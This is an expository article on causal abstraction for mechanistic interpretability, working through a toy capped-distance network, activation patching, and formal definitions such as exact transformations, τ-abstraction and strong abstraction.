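# When a neural network admits a consistent high-level causal graph

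## What it means to draw a causal graph of a network

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units. Each unit combines numbers from other units according to fixed weights and passes on the result, called its activation. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given unit is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out afterwards. Researchers often use a small diagram to explain how a network of thousands or billions of units gets from input to output. The diagram has a few boxes, with labels such as "the first pair is equal" or "carry the one", connected by arrows. Each box stands for a group of activations, and each arrow stands for a causal influence.

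Causal abstraction, the study of when a coarse causal description fits a finer one, gives a definite answer to whether a causal graph is true of a particular network. Researchers have also applied it to weather, brains and epidemics. It suits neural networks unusually well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, an experimenter can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

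### A network as a set of equations

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one equation per variable that computes its value from the others. A feedforward network, in which signals run from input to output without looping back, already has this form. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) proves this by writing each neuron as a function of the layer before it.

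Here is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four ReLU units, which replace negative results with zero.

- H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- K = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − 2)
- Y = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − K)

The network computes the distance between two numbers, capped at 2, and outputs it as Y. On the input (4, 3), the units H₁, H₂ and K take the values 1, 0 and 0, and Y is 1. On (6, 1), they take the values 5, 0 and 3, and Y is 2.

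The equations induce the graph. One variable is a parent of another, and has an arrow to it, if changing the first changes the second under at least one setting of all the remaining variables. For example, H₂ is a parent of K because, with H₁ fixed at 3, changing H₂ from 0 to 1 changes K from 1 to 2. With H₁ at 0, the same change leaves K at 0, but one setting in which K changes is enough. The inputs affect Y only through H₁ and H₂, so they are not parents of Y. The full graph has arrows from both inputs to H₁ and H₂, from H₁ and H₂ to K, and from H₁, H₂ and K to Y.

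The low-level model is the network itself, with its activations as variables. It is a complete and correct causal graph, but for a network of realistic size it is useless to a human reader. At the other extreme, Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that any network has a trivial causal model with a single variable, which the whole network computes from the input. That graph is also correct but useless, and the interesting graphs have a level of detail between these two.

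### Interventions and patching

An intervention fixes one or more variables at chosen values and recomputes everything downstream. Formally, it replaces each fixed variable's equation with a constant, which removes the arrows into that variable but keeps the arrows out of it. For example, if the input is (6, 1) and we set K to 0, H₁ is still 5 but nothing offsets it, so Y is 5 instead of 2, which indicates that K supplies the cap.

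Setting a component to zero is crude in a language model, because one component may carry many kinds of information and zeroing it destroys all of them. Activation patching instead replaces the component's value with one from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the standard method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt, the source, and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The two prompts share language and grammar, so the experiment holds those constant.

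In the four-unit network, let (4, 3) be the base input, the one that receives the patch, and (6, 1) the source.

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | K | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (4, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source (6, 1) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Base, with H₁ from the source | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Base, with H₂ from the source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base, with K from the source | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Patching H₁ reproduces the source's output in full. Patching H₂ has no effect, but only because H₂ is zero in both runs. With (1, 6) as the source, the patch would set H₂ to 5 and Y would rise to 2. A patching result always reflects the difference between two particular inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish the two leaders and misses any that only establish that the answer is a country. In the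 last row, Y falls to 0, which neither run outputs, because the patch puts the network into a state (H₁ at 1, K at 3) that no input produces.

The causal abstraction literature calls this operation an interchange intervention. An experimenter runs the model on a base input while fixing some variables at the values they take on a source input. Geiger and colleagues define it for several sources at once, so H₁ could come from (6, 1) and H₂ from (1, 6). Both would then equal 5, though an ordinary input makes at most one of them positive. Their definition also covers any causal model with inputs and outputs. Comparing models depends on this, because it lets the experimenter perform "the same" interchange on a network and on a three-box diagram and check whether the outputs agree.

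### Direct and total effects

Patching H₁ from 1 to 5 raised Y by 1. This is the total effect of the change, because everything downstream of H₁ was allowed to respond. H₁ affects Y both directly, along its own arrow, and through K. To isolate the direct effect, we hold K at its old value of 0 while setting H₁ to 5. Y is then 5, a rise of 4. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the difference as intervening on an edge of the graph instead of on a node. The usual technique for intervening on an edge is path patching, which sends the new value to one chosen recipient while every other unit still receives the old one.

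To measure the remaining, indirect effect, we keep H₁ at 1 as an input to Y but set K to 3, the value it would have had. Y drops from 1 to 0, so the indirect effect is −1.

The direct effect (+4) and the indirect effect (−1) sum to +3, but the total effect is +1. The remaining −2 is an interaction, because the effect of K's subtraction depends on H₁. When H₁ is only 1, the ReLU stops Y at zero and hides most of K's influence. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total effect always splits into a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and an interaction. The interaction is why the two ways of patching K disagree. Patching K's value from the source run into the base run gives an effect of −1, while resetting K to 0 in the source run gives an effect of −3 for K.

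Large language models have many such detours. Nearly all of them are transformers, whose skip connections carry information past every component, so no component is the only path. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models (the components that move information between words) by patching in each direction. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was as low as 0.15 for GPT-2 medium when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name and the prompts differed more. A claim about a head's effect therefore needs to specify which effect and which host run.

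A total effect can also vanish while the direct effect is large. Between inputs (6, 1) and (5, 2), H₁ falls from 5 to 3, K falls from 3 to 1, and Y stays at 2. If K is held at 3, the same fall in H₁ lowers Y to 0. An experimenter who patched H₁ between these two inputs and looked only at the output would conclude that H₁ did nothing, even though the arrow from H₁ to Y is real.

### Circuits and high-level graphs

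"The causal graph" of a behaviour can mean two different things. One is the circuit, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a subgraph of the network's own computational graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, or features found in the activations, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers look for a small subgraph that still reproduces some behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. In the toy network, H₂ and K are both zero as long as x₁ exceeds x₂ by no more than 2, so fixing them at zero changes no output in that range. The path from the inputs through H₁ to Y is therefore a circuit for that range. On the input (6, 1), which falls outside it, the circuit gives 5 but the network gives 2.

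A high-level graph has new variables, such as the distance D between the two inputs, with the equations D = |x₁ − x₂| and Y = min(D, 2). D is the sum of two units in the network, H₁ and H₂, rather than a unit itself. The pair forms a cell, which is a group of low-level variables that jointly stand for one high-level variable. K belongs to no cell, so the high-level graph omits it. The cell's settings (5, 0) and (0, 5) both count as D = 5. Merging them is legitimate only if they have the same high-level effects, a requirement called the invariance condition.

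A circuit is thus a selection of the network's own parts, while a high-level graph redescribes what the network computes. The distinction is a little less sharp when a circuit's nodes are features, since a feature may be a direction spread across many units, but one still has to explain what those nodes compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has separate tracks for finding the components behind a behaviour and for locating a given high-level variable, such as the carry in an addition, among the activations. Sun and Toneva reserve the word "interpretation" for the high-level model, and they stress that one circuit can support several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits.

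### The question

Because the analyst invents the variables of a high-level graph, they must be connected to the network in some way. Matching the network's outputs on ordinary inputs is not enough. For example, a rival to D could use the same cell to define a variable W that records which input is larger, with the value "second" if H₂ is positive and "first" otherwise. The rival graph computes Y by subtracting the smaller input from the larger, using W to determine which is which, and capping the result at 2. Its output matches the network's for every input.

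We can test both graphs by running the network on the base input (4, 3) while setting the cell (H₁, H₂) to (0, 5), its value on the input (1, 6). The network then computes K = 3 and Y = 2. On the graph with D, the matching intervention sets D to 5, and the equation gives min(5, 2) = 2. On the rival graph, the matching intervention sets W to "second", so the equation subtracts 4 from 3 and returns −1. The rival graph is wrong because it needs arrows from the inputs to Y that bypass the cell, whereas the network's inputs affect Y only through H₁ and H₂.

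The standard that D meets and W fails compares two ways of getting from an intervention on the network to a high-level state. The first is to carry out the intervention, let the network settle, and translate the resulting state into high-level terms. The second is to translate the intervention itself, carry it out on the high-level model, and let that model settle. If both give the same high-level state for every intervention the graph covers, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the network, and the network behaves in every covered respect as if the graph's variables and arrows existed. The question is whether a given network has a high-level graph, with at least one variable between input and output, for which the two results always match.

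We can't say whether a network admits a causal graph until we have fixed three things, one of which is how its activations are grouped. If the cell for D contained only H₁, no translation could work, because H₁ is 0 both on (1, 6), where the distance is 5, and on (3, 3), where the distance is 0.

Whether a graph is consistent also depends on which interventions are allowed. If the experimenter can only change the input, both W and D pass. If interventions on whole cells are also allowed, W fails. If the experimenter can also set K by hand, D fails too: on the base input, setting K to 3 changes Y to 0 but leaves D at 1, and the high-level equation then gives Y = 1. Giving K its own box would fix this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that published uses of "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" often leave the class of interventions unstated, so two papers that use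 the same terms may be describing different things.

The last choice is which alignment maps to permit. These are the functions that turn a state of the network into a state of the high-level model. Adding two activations is a simple example. A stricter analyst might require each high-level variable to be readable from a single unit, which would rule out D and, in trained networks, probably most things worth finding. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual progression to more permissive maps, from rotations of the activation space to any invertible linear map and then to nonlinear maps, which have some justification because networks do seem to store some information nonlinearly. Each step makes a matching graph easier to find, but finding one is then less informative. If any invertible function is allowed, every network can be matched to every algorithm.

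## When two causal models agree about interventions

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave a standard form to the test that D passed and W failed. They asked when two causal models at different levels of detail can both be true of one system, such as a gas described by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. The relation they defined, called an exact transformation, proved too permissive, and in most of the later theory researchers have tried to tighten it without losing the useful cases.

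### Exact transformations

In this framework, a causal model consists of its equations, a probability distribution over whatever enters from outside (for a neural network, the input), and a list of the interventions the analyst allows. The list is part of the model because a graph can be right about some interventions and wrong about others, as the example of unit K showed.

Two maps connect the models: the alignment map, written τ, and an intervention map, written ω, which assigns a high-level intervention to each low-level intervention on the list. Write P_L(i) for the distribution of low-level states under intervention i, and P_H(j) for the distribution of high-level states under intervention j. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every i on the list,

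τ(P_L(i)) = P_H(ω(i)).

The left side applies the edit and then the translation, while the right side applies them in the opposite order. In the toy network, ω maps "set (H₁, H₂) to (0, 5)" to "set D to 5".

Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on ω, one of which is that it must be surjective, meaning every intervention on the high-level list is the image of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise, the graph would make predictions about settings of D that nobody could bring about in the network.

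The map ω must also preserve order. One intervention precedes another if the second fixes everything the first does, at the same values, and possibly more. For example, setting H₁ to 5 precedes setting (H₁, H₂) to (5, 0). Whenever i precedes j, ω(i) must precede or equal ω(j). If an experimenter patches one component and then a second, leaving the first patch in place, the high-level description of the second step should likewise keep everything fixed in the first.

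The converse need not hold, so ω(i) can precede ω(j) even when i does not precede j. Otherwise, two interventions with the same image would precede each other and so be identical, and no high-level graph could treat (5, 0) and (0, 5) as the same setting of D.

Rubenstein and colleagues point out that, for a given network and τ, there may be no causal model that produces the translated distributions. An intervention in a causal model holds at least one variable constant, so a translated distribution in which nothing is constant cannot come from an intervention. Suppose the toy network receives (6, 1) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and the experimenter sets H₁ to 1. Then D and Y are both 1 on the first input and 2 on the second. Neither is constant, so no intervention on D or Y matches. Doing nothing does not match either, because the untouched network has D = 5 on (6, 1) and D = 1 on (3,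 4). Changing the high-level equations cannot fix this, so the analyst has to exclude edits of H₁ alone from the allowed interventions or give H₁ and H₂ separate high-level variables.

### Why the order of edits matters

The equation can hold for every intervention even when ω is misleading. Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples, both with a low-level model in which X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and some noise. The high-level variable Y₁ stands for X₁ + X₂, and Y₂ stands for X₃.

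In their Example 7, X₂ is always the negative of X₁. Suppose a coin toss sets X₁ to +1 or −1. In the high-level model, Y₁ is a coin toss between +1 and −1, and Y₂ is Y₁ plus noise.

| Edit to the low-level model | Resulting X₁ + X₂ | High-level edit that matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always 0 | Set Y₁ to 0 |
| Set X₂ to 0 | +1 or −1 | None |
| Set X₁ and X₂ to 0 | Always 0 | Set Y₁ to 0 |

All three rows satisfy the equation, and ω is surjective. But under ω, the untouched system counts as intervened upon and an edited system as untouched.

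Order preservation excludes this map. The low-level "do nothing" precedes every other low-level intervention, so its image under ω must precede or equal every other image. Because ω is surjective, one of those images is the high-level "do nothing". No other high-level intervention precedes that one, so ω must map the low-level "do nothing" to the high-level "do nothing".

Example 8 shows that matching the two models on each intervention is not enough, because the matched interventions may not combine in the same way. Keep the same equation for X₃, but let X₁ always be 1 and let X₂ vary. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1 on every run, so ω sends this intervention to "set Y₁ to 1". Setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 makes the sum 0, so ω sends that intervention to "set Y₁ to 0". ω also sends the empty intervention to the empty intervention, and the models match in every case. Now suppose an experimenter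 sets X₂ to 0 and then sets X₁ to 0 as well. The second step adds to the first in the low-level model but contradicts it in the high-level model, because Y₁ cannot be both 1 and 0.

The problem arises because setting X₂ determines the sum only as long as X₁ never varies. A unit that happens to be constant across a set of test inputs could cause the same problem in a network. Checking for order preservation reveals the problem, and intervention algebras extend this idea to describe more fully how edits combine.

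### When an average can be a variable

Averaging is a familiar way to simplify a system with many parts, and Rubenstein and colleagues proved a theorem about when it works. In their example, n units W₁ to Wₙ feed m units Z₁ to Zₘ through a matrix of weights A, with noise added to each Z. The high-level model has one variable for the average of the W units and one for the average of the Z units. The allowed interventions set all of W, all of Z, both or neither. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if every column of A has the same sum, a.

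Column j holds the weights by which Wⱼ affects the Z units, so its sum measures the total influence of Wⱼ on the next layer. If all the totals are equal, it makes no difference which W unit carries the activity. Leaving out the noise:

average of Z = (1/m) × Σⱼ (sum of column j) × Wⱼ = (a/m) × Σⱼ Wⱼ = (an/m) × average of W.

Two small weight matrices show the theorem working and failing.

| Rows of A | Column sums | W | Z | Average of W | Average of Z |
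|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 3 and 3 | (1, 3) | (7, 5) | 2 | 6 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 3 and 3 | (4, 0) | (4, 8) | 2 | 6 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 2) | 3 and 4 | (1, 3) | (7, 8) | 2 | 7.5 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 2) | 3 and 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 8) | 2 | 6 |

With the first matrix, the average of W is enough to predict the average of Z. With the second, the average of Z also depends on which values of W produce that average, so "set the average of W to 2" has no single effect. Setting total blood cholesterol to a given level has no single effect on heart disease for the same reason.

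*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the coefficient as an/m. The 2017 paper prints a/m because its proof drops the factor n when it replaces the sum of the W units with their average. Here a is 3 and n and m are both 2, so an/m is 3 and gives the correct average of 6 for Z, while a/m would give 3.

A two-box graph is still possible when the column sums are unequal, but it needs a weighted sum as its summary instead of the plain average. For the second matrix, the weighted sum 3W₁ + 4W₂ is 15 on (1, 3) and 12 on (4, 0), and the average of Z is half that sum in both cases. Nothing in training pushes column sums to be equal, so a real network is more likely to have a weighted summary than a plain average.

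Another of their theorems justifies leaving K out of the graph with D. If no intervention on the list sets a variable, the analyst may delete it and substitute its equation into the equations of its children. Substituting K = max(0, D − 2) into Y = max(0, D − K) gives Y = min(D, 2). The analyst may also delete a variable with no children, even if some interventions set it, and ω then omits that variable from those interventions.

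Exactness can also hold between a model without loops and one with a loop. Suppose two quantities update each other at every time step, each becoming half of the other's previous value plus 1. Both settle at 2. The arrows run only from one step to the next, so the graph over time has no loop. A model of the settled values has just two variables, each equal to half the other plus 1, so its graph is a loop. If someone holds one quantity at 0 permanently, the other settles at 1, which is also the value the looped equations give. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exactness holds for linear systems that settle from any starting point under constant noise. A cyclic causal graph can therefore be read as describing the values at which a process settles, without implying that anything causes itself.

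### Requiring agreement on every input

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformations can relate models that nobody would say describe the same thing. Their Example 3.4 works for any two models. For instance, suppose the toy network and a model of a thermostat each run in one fixed setting, with no interventions allowed, and τ maps every state of the network to the single state that the thermostat reaches. The translated distribution then puts all its weight on that state, as does the thermostat model's own distribution, so the thermostat model is an exact transformation of the network. The same construction works in reverse.

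Their first remedy is the uniform transformation, which requires the same τ and ω to work for every distribution over low-level inputs, though the high-level distribution may change with the low-level one. They prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a map from low-level inputs to high-level inputs that satisfies a condition for every input and every allowed intervention. Running the low-level model and applying τ to the result must give the same state as running the high-level model on the mapped input under the corresponding intervention. The condition must hold for each input separately because some distributions put all their weight on a single input, so mismatches on different inputs can't average out. This is the natural version of the test for a deterministic network.

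The forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a low-level model in which the input X₁ determines X₃, X₃ determines the output, and a second input X₂ affects neither. The two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. A three-variable chain whose first variable takes its value from X₂ therefore matches the model under every intervention on the middle variable, even though X₂ is the wrong cause. If the input (X₁, X₂) = (1, 0) is also allowed, the chain predicts an output of 0, but the model outputs 1.

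The post's author holds that the chain is a bad explanation even on the two original inputs. A commenter replied that it would be acceptable with the explicit condition X₁ = X₂, and the author answered that this condition makes the predictions correct but not the mechanism. The author seems right about mechanism. Even if a graph is exact on the narrow set of inputs where it was checked, that does not establish which of two perfectly correlated inputs affects the output.

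Uniformity does not rule out the thermostat example, though Beckers and Halpern write that it does. Their τ is constant, so it maps every distribution over network inputs to the same thermostat state with probability 1, and the thermostat's one setting matches each of those distributions. Their later requirement that τ be surjective does exclude the example, because every high-level state must then be the translation of some low-level state.

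### Deriving the intervention map from the alignment map

So far the analyst chooses τ and ω separately, and Beckers and Halpern's Example 3.10 shows a problem with this freedom. Its two models have the same binary variables, X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and the only allowed interventions set X₁. In the second, there is no arrow between the variables, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω maps "set X₁ to 0" to "set both to 0", and likewise for 1, the models agree on the result of every allowed intervention, and each is a uniform transformation of the other. But neither can be a higher-level description of the other, because only one has an arrow.

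Example 3.11 makes the high-level model richer than the low-level one by adding a switch X* with arrows to every other variable. When X* is 1, the original equations apply, and when it is 0, the variables behave arbitrarily. If τ always sets X* to 1 and no allowed intervention touches the switch, the enlarged model counts as a uniform transformation of the original, even though its behavior at X* = 0 corresponds to nothing in the low-level model.

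Beckers and Halpern address both examples with a relation called τ-abstraction. It requires τ to be surjective, which removes the idle switch, and it derives ω from τ instead of letting the analyst choose it. To find the image of a low-level intervention, we apply τ to every low-level state compatible with it, including states that no input would produce. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the image. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no image and cannot be on the list.

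The states with (H₁, H₂) = (0, 5) translate into all the states with D = 5, so the image of setting H₁ to 0 and H₂ to 5 is "set D to 5". The states with H₁ = 5 translate into all the states with D at least 5. No intervention on D produces that set, so setting H₁ to 5 has no image. In Example 3.10, τ changes nothing, so ω must also change nothing, and the chain and the unconnected pair no longer count as matching.

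Order preservation now follows automatically. If one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, it is compatible with fewer states, so its translated set of states lies inside the other's. Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* that a τ-abstraction is an exact transformation for every distribution over inputs. They illustrate the relation with a model that multiplies two integers, where τ records only whether each number is even. The product is even exactly when at least one factor is, so the high-level model computes a logical "or". Setting the first integer to 6 and setting it to 8 both translate to the high-level intervention that makes it even.

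Massidda and colleagues mainly study interventions that replace an equation with another equation instead of a constant, as happens when someone changes a network's weights. Suppose a low-level model multiplies two integers, and the high-level model tracks only whether each number is even or odd. If an experimenter makes the low-level model double the second integer, that integer is always even, so the edit counts as the ordinary intervention "second is even". Other edits are ambiguous. If the two integers can never both be odd and the experimenter replaces their product with their sum, the high-level rule could be "even if both integers are even or both are odd" or "even if both are even". These rules differ only when both integers are odd, which no input produces. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the models to match on all states, reachable or not.

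### Strong abstraction and its hard cases

Under a τ-abstraction, the analyst can still leave interventions off the list. Strong abstraction also removes this choice by requiring the low-level list to contain every intervention to which τ gives an image, and the high-level list to contain every intervention that the high-level variables permit. Several reasonable models do not meet both requirements, but the parity model does, because each low-level edit of a variable has an image and each high-level edit is achievable.

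Beckers and Halpern's Example 3.16 describes a falling object by its velocity v, height h and mass m at the low level, and by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh at the high level. Setting the mass to 2 leaves velocity and height free, so the two energies can still take any values, and the rule for finding images treats the intervention as doing nothing at the high level. But if v, h and m all start at 1, changing the mass to 2 doubles the energies from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62, while the high-level model predicts no change. The high-level model becomes a τ-abstraction if the analyst allows only interventions that set all three low-level variables together.

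In Example 3.18, three independent binary variables feed two overlapping summaries: Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. Setting X₃ to 0 leaves all four combinations of Y₁ and Y₂ possible, so, like leaving the system alone, it counts as doing nothing to the summaries. In the state (0, 0, 1), however, it changes both summaries from 1 to 0. Beckers and Halpern preserve the abstraction by allowing only interventions that include setting X₃ to 0, which excludes leaving the system alone.

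Examples that look harmless have the same problem. In the averaging theorem, the average of W can still take any value after W₁ is set to 5, because W₂ can offset the change. The rule therefore treats the edit as having no effect, although it moves the average from 2 to 4 when W = (1, 3). The averaging theorem is not a strong abstraction by Beckers and Halpern's own definition, although they list it as one. The graph with D also fails, because D can still take any value from 0 upwards after H₁ is set to 0. A count of 33 votes doesn't have this problem, because fixing one vote as a "yes" rules out a count of 0 and fixing it as a "no" rules out a count of 33. Whether a summary is a strong abstraction can thus depend on something as incidental as whether its parts have a limited range.

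Strong abstraction can also fail when the high-level variables cannot vary independently. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, with one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. An experimenter can set both counts together, but setting one can limit the values the other can take.

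Constructive abstraction also requires that the low-level variables can be divided into cells, one for each high-level variable and perhaps with some variables left over, so that each high-level variable is computed from its own cell alone. Beckers and Halpern define it as a special case of strong abstraction, so the problem with partial edits applies here too.

Later definitions avoid this problem. Geiger and colleagues build constructive abstraction on an alignment, which gives each high-level variable a cell and a function for reading its value. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, start from the high-level interventions and match each one with edits that set whole cells. An edit to part of a cell, or to a leftover variable like K, then has no high-level counterpart, so the graph does not predict its effect. The averages and D both qualify under this definition.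 This is the sense of constructive abstraction that suits interpretability, where an experimenter patches a chosen group of activations as a block. It is still stricter than exact transformation. Geiger and colleagues cite Examples 3.10 and 3.11 as exact transformations that are not constructive.

Lorenz and Tull write that the field has no consensus on which definition of agreement fits which situation. They add a stricter definition, which requires each high-level equation, taken alone, to match a particular piece of the low-level computation.

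### Whether strong abstractions must be constructive

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions" that they did not specify. If that were true, requiring the full set of interventions would guarantee separate cells. An interpretability researcher could then look for high-level variables in separate groups of activations without missing any strong abstraction.

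In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth proposed a fluid as a counterexample, but he withdrew it in the comments. The low-level model tracks the position and momentum of each particle, while the high-level model tracks the density of mass and momentum at each place. The density at a place depends on whichever particles are there, and those change as the fluid moves, so no fixed division of the particles into cells will work. Wentworth withdrew the example because he found that the fluid model is not a τ-abstraction of the particle model. A reader reported similar trouble, saying that all their attempted counterexamples either were not strong abstractions or contained loops.

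Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, present what they take to be counterexamples to the conjecture. In one, two units, A and B, jointly encode two concepts along directions that do not line up with either unit, such as A + B and A − B. Each concept depends on both units, so the units cannot be divided into separate cells for the two concepts. But Beckers and Halpern allow only edits that set units. Setting A to 1 forces the two concepts to sum to 2, which is not an intervention on either of them, and setting both units fixes both concepts. No allowed edit fixes A + B while leaving A − B free, so the abstraction is not strong in their sense. The example works only if the experimenter may edit a direction directly. Interpretability researchers often do this, but allowing it changes the conjecture. Lorenz and Tull also treat strong abstractions as generally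 allowing high-level variables to share low-level ones.

Wentworth's replacement for the fluid comes closer. Its low-level model shuffles some variables at random, then computes an output from each, while the high-level model undoes the shuffle. He attached separate noise to each output, which prevents the models from matching on individual inputs because changing the shuffle moves the noise from one variable to another. A small version without the noise works.

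Let x₁, x₂ and a switch s be binary. If s is 0, output Y₁ copies x₁ and Y₂ copies x₂. If s is 1, Y₁ copies x₂ and Y₂ copies x₁. The high-level model has no switch, so Z₁ always copies x₁ and Z₂ always copies x₂. The map τ leaves x₁ and x₂ unchanged and sets Z₁ and Z₂ to the values of Y₁ and Y₂, swapped when s is 1. We can check that this is a strong abstraction by going through the possible interventions.

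- Setting x₁ or x₂ has the same meaning in both models.
- Setting s alone counts as doing nothing, and it does leave Z₁ and Z₂ unchanged, because the outputs and the way of reading them swap together.
- Setting s to 0 and Y₁ to 1 counts as setting Z₁ to 1. With s at 1, the same edit of Y₁ sets Z₂. Every high-level intervention is achievable in this way.
- Setting Y₁ without setting s has no image, because it leaves open which of Z₁ and Z₂ has taken the value.
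- Setting both outputs to the same value fixes both Z₁ and Z₂ at that value. Setting them to different values without setting s has no image.

Z₁ and Z₂ each depend on all of s, Y₁ and Y₂, so they have no separate cells. No other grouping of the five variables helps, because s determines whether Y₁ or Y₂ responds to x₁. The conjecture is therefore false in general. It could hold only under a technical condition that excludes models in which one variable controls where another sends its value. That would be a major restriction for language models, because their attention heads take information from different words depending on what the words are. In such a network, a real high-level variable may have no fixed location among the activations.

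### A graph of a graph

Analysts rarely turn a network into a three-box diagram in one step. They may first reduce the network to a circuit, then merge units into variables, then simplify the variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose, so if each step is exact, the whole chain is exact and needs no separate test.

To prove that exact transformations compose, suppose that τ₁ and ω₁ give an exact transformation from a network to an intermediate model, and that τ₂ and ω₂ give one from the intermediate model to a final model. The combined transformation applies τ₁ and then τ₂, and maps interventions with ω₁ and then ω₂. The combined intervention map is surjective and preserves order because ω₁ and ω₂ both do. For any allowed intervention i on the network, τ₁ turns the network's distribution under i into the intermediate model's distribution under ω₁(i), because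 the first transformation is exact. Because the second is also exact, τ₂ turns this into the final model's distribution under ω₂(ω₁(i)). The combined transformation therefore satisfies the equation for an exact transformation from the network to the final model. Beckers and Halpern note that uniform transformations also compose.

In the toy network, suppose the allowed interventions set the pair (H₁, H₂), or Y, or both, or nothing. Dropping K is one exact step, and replacing H₁ and H₂ by D is another. A third step replaces D by C = min(D, 2), which leaves the equation Y = C. The edit that sets (H₁, H₂) to (0, 5) becomes "set D to 5" after the second step and "set C to 2" after the third, and Y is 2 at every level. Computing C directly from the network as min(H₁ + H₂, 2) gives the same result.

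This works only if the lists of interventions fit together. If the second step covers only edits that set D to 2 or less, it doesn't cover the edit that the first step turned into "set D to 5", and the final graph is exact only for the smaller set of edits. Each step can narrow but not widen the range of edits that the graph covers. The proof also requires both equations to hold exactly, so it doesn't apply to a chain of steps that are each only nearly right.

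## Which groupings of activations give well-defined variables

In the capped-distance network, D and W use the same cell, (H₁, H₂), and differ only in which of its settings they merge. W merges (5, 0), which leads to an output of 2, with (1, 0), which leads to an output of 1. "W = first" therefore has more than one effect on the output, so no equation can give its effect, even if the equation also uses the inputs.

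### Merged settings must have the same effects

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state the invariance condition formally. Write F_C(v) for the setting that the network's equations give to cell C when the network is in state v, and τ_C for the function that assigns each setting of C its merged value. The condition is that whenever two states v and v′ translate to the same high-level state, every cell C satisfies

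τ_C(F_C(v)) = τ_C(F_C(v′)).

If the model contains noise, this must hold for each value of the noise separately.

In a deterministic network, the condition holds exactly when every cell has a high-level equation. Suppose first that each cell C has such an equation, G_C, so that G_C(τ(v)) = τ_C(F_C(v)) for every state v. If τ(v) = τ(v′), then G_C(τ(v)) = G_C(τ(v′)), so τ_C(F_C(v)) = τ_C(F_C(v′)) and the condition holds. Now suppose the condition holds. For each high-level state z, let G_C(z) be τ_C(F_C(v)) for any network state v that translates to z. By the condition, every such v gives the same value, so G_C is well defined.

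These equations also give correct results under interventions, provided the cells can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. We can check this one cell at a time, in that order. A cell that the experimenter sets has matching values in the two models because the intervention map translated the setting. Any other cell has matching values because the values of everything it depends on already match.

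The condition applies each of the network's equations only once, so a grouping can seem to fail it when some variables lie outside the cells. In the capped-distance network, the states (H₁, H₂, K) = (5, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 0) both have D = 5, but the equation for Y gives 2 in the first and 5 in the second. D seems to fail the condition until we substitute K's equation into Y's, as before. Arrows between members of the same cell also require substitution. Xia and Bareinboim make these substitutions in a worked example but don't mention them in their definition.

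Their main example of a failed merge is total cholesterol. Blood carries cholesterol as HDL, which lowers the risk of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. In their simplified model, each is low (0) or high (1), and the risk is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise.

| HDL | LDL | Risk of heart disease | HDL + LDL | LDL − HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
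| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

Setting the total to 1 could mean either of the middle rows, so its effect on the risk is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which row is chosen. Xia and Bareinboim suggest that this ambiguity explains why real studies of total cholesterol often conflict. The difference LDL − HDL works because it merges only the top and bottom rows, which have the same risk. One can go further than they do and merge the third row with those two, which leaves a variable with two values, "high LDL without high HDL" and "anything else".

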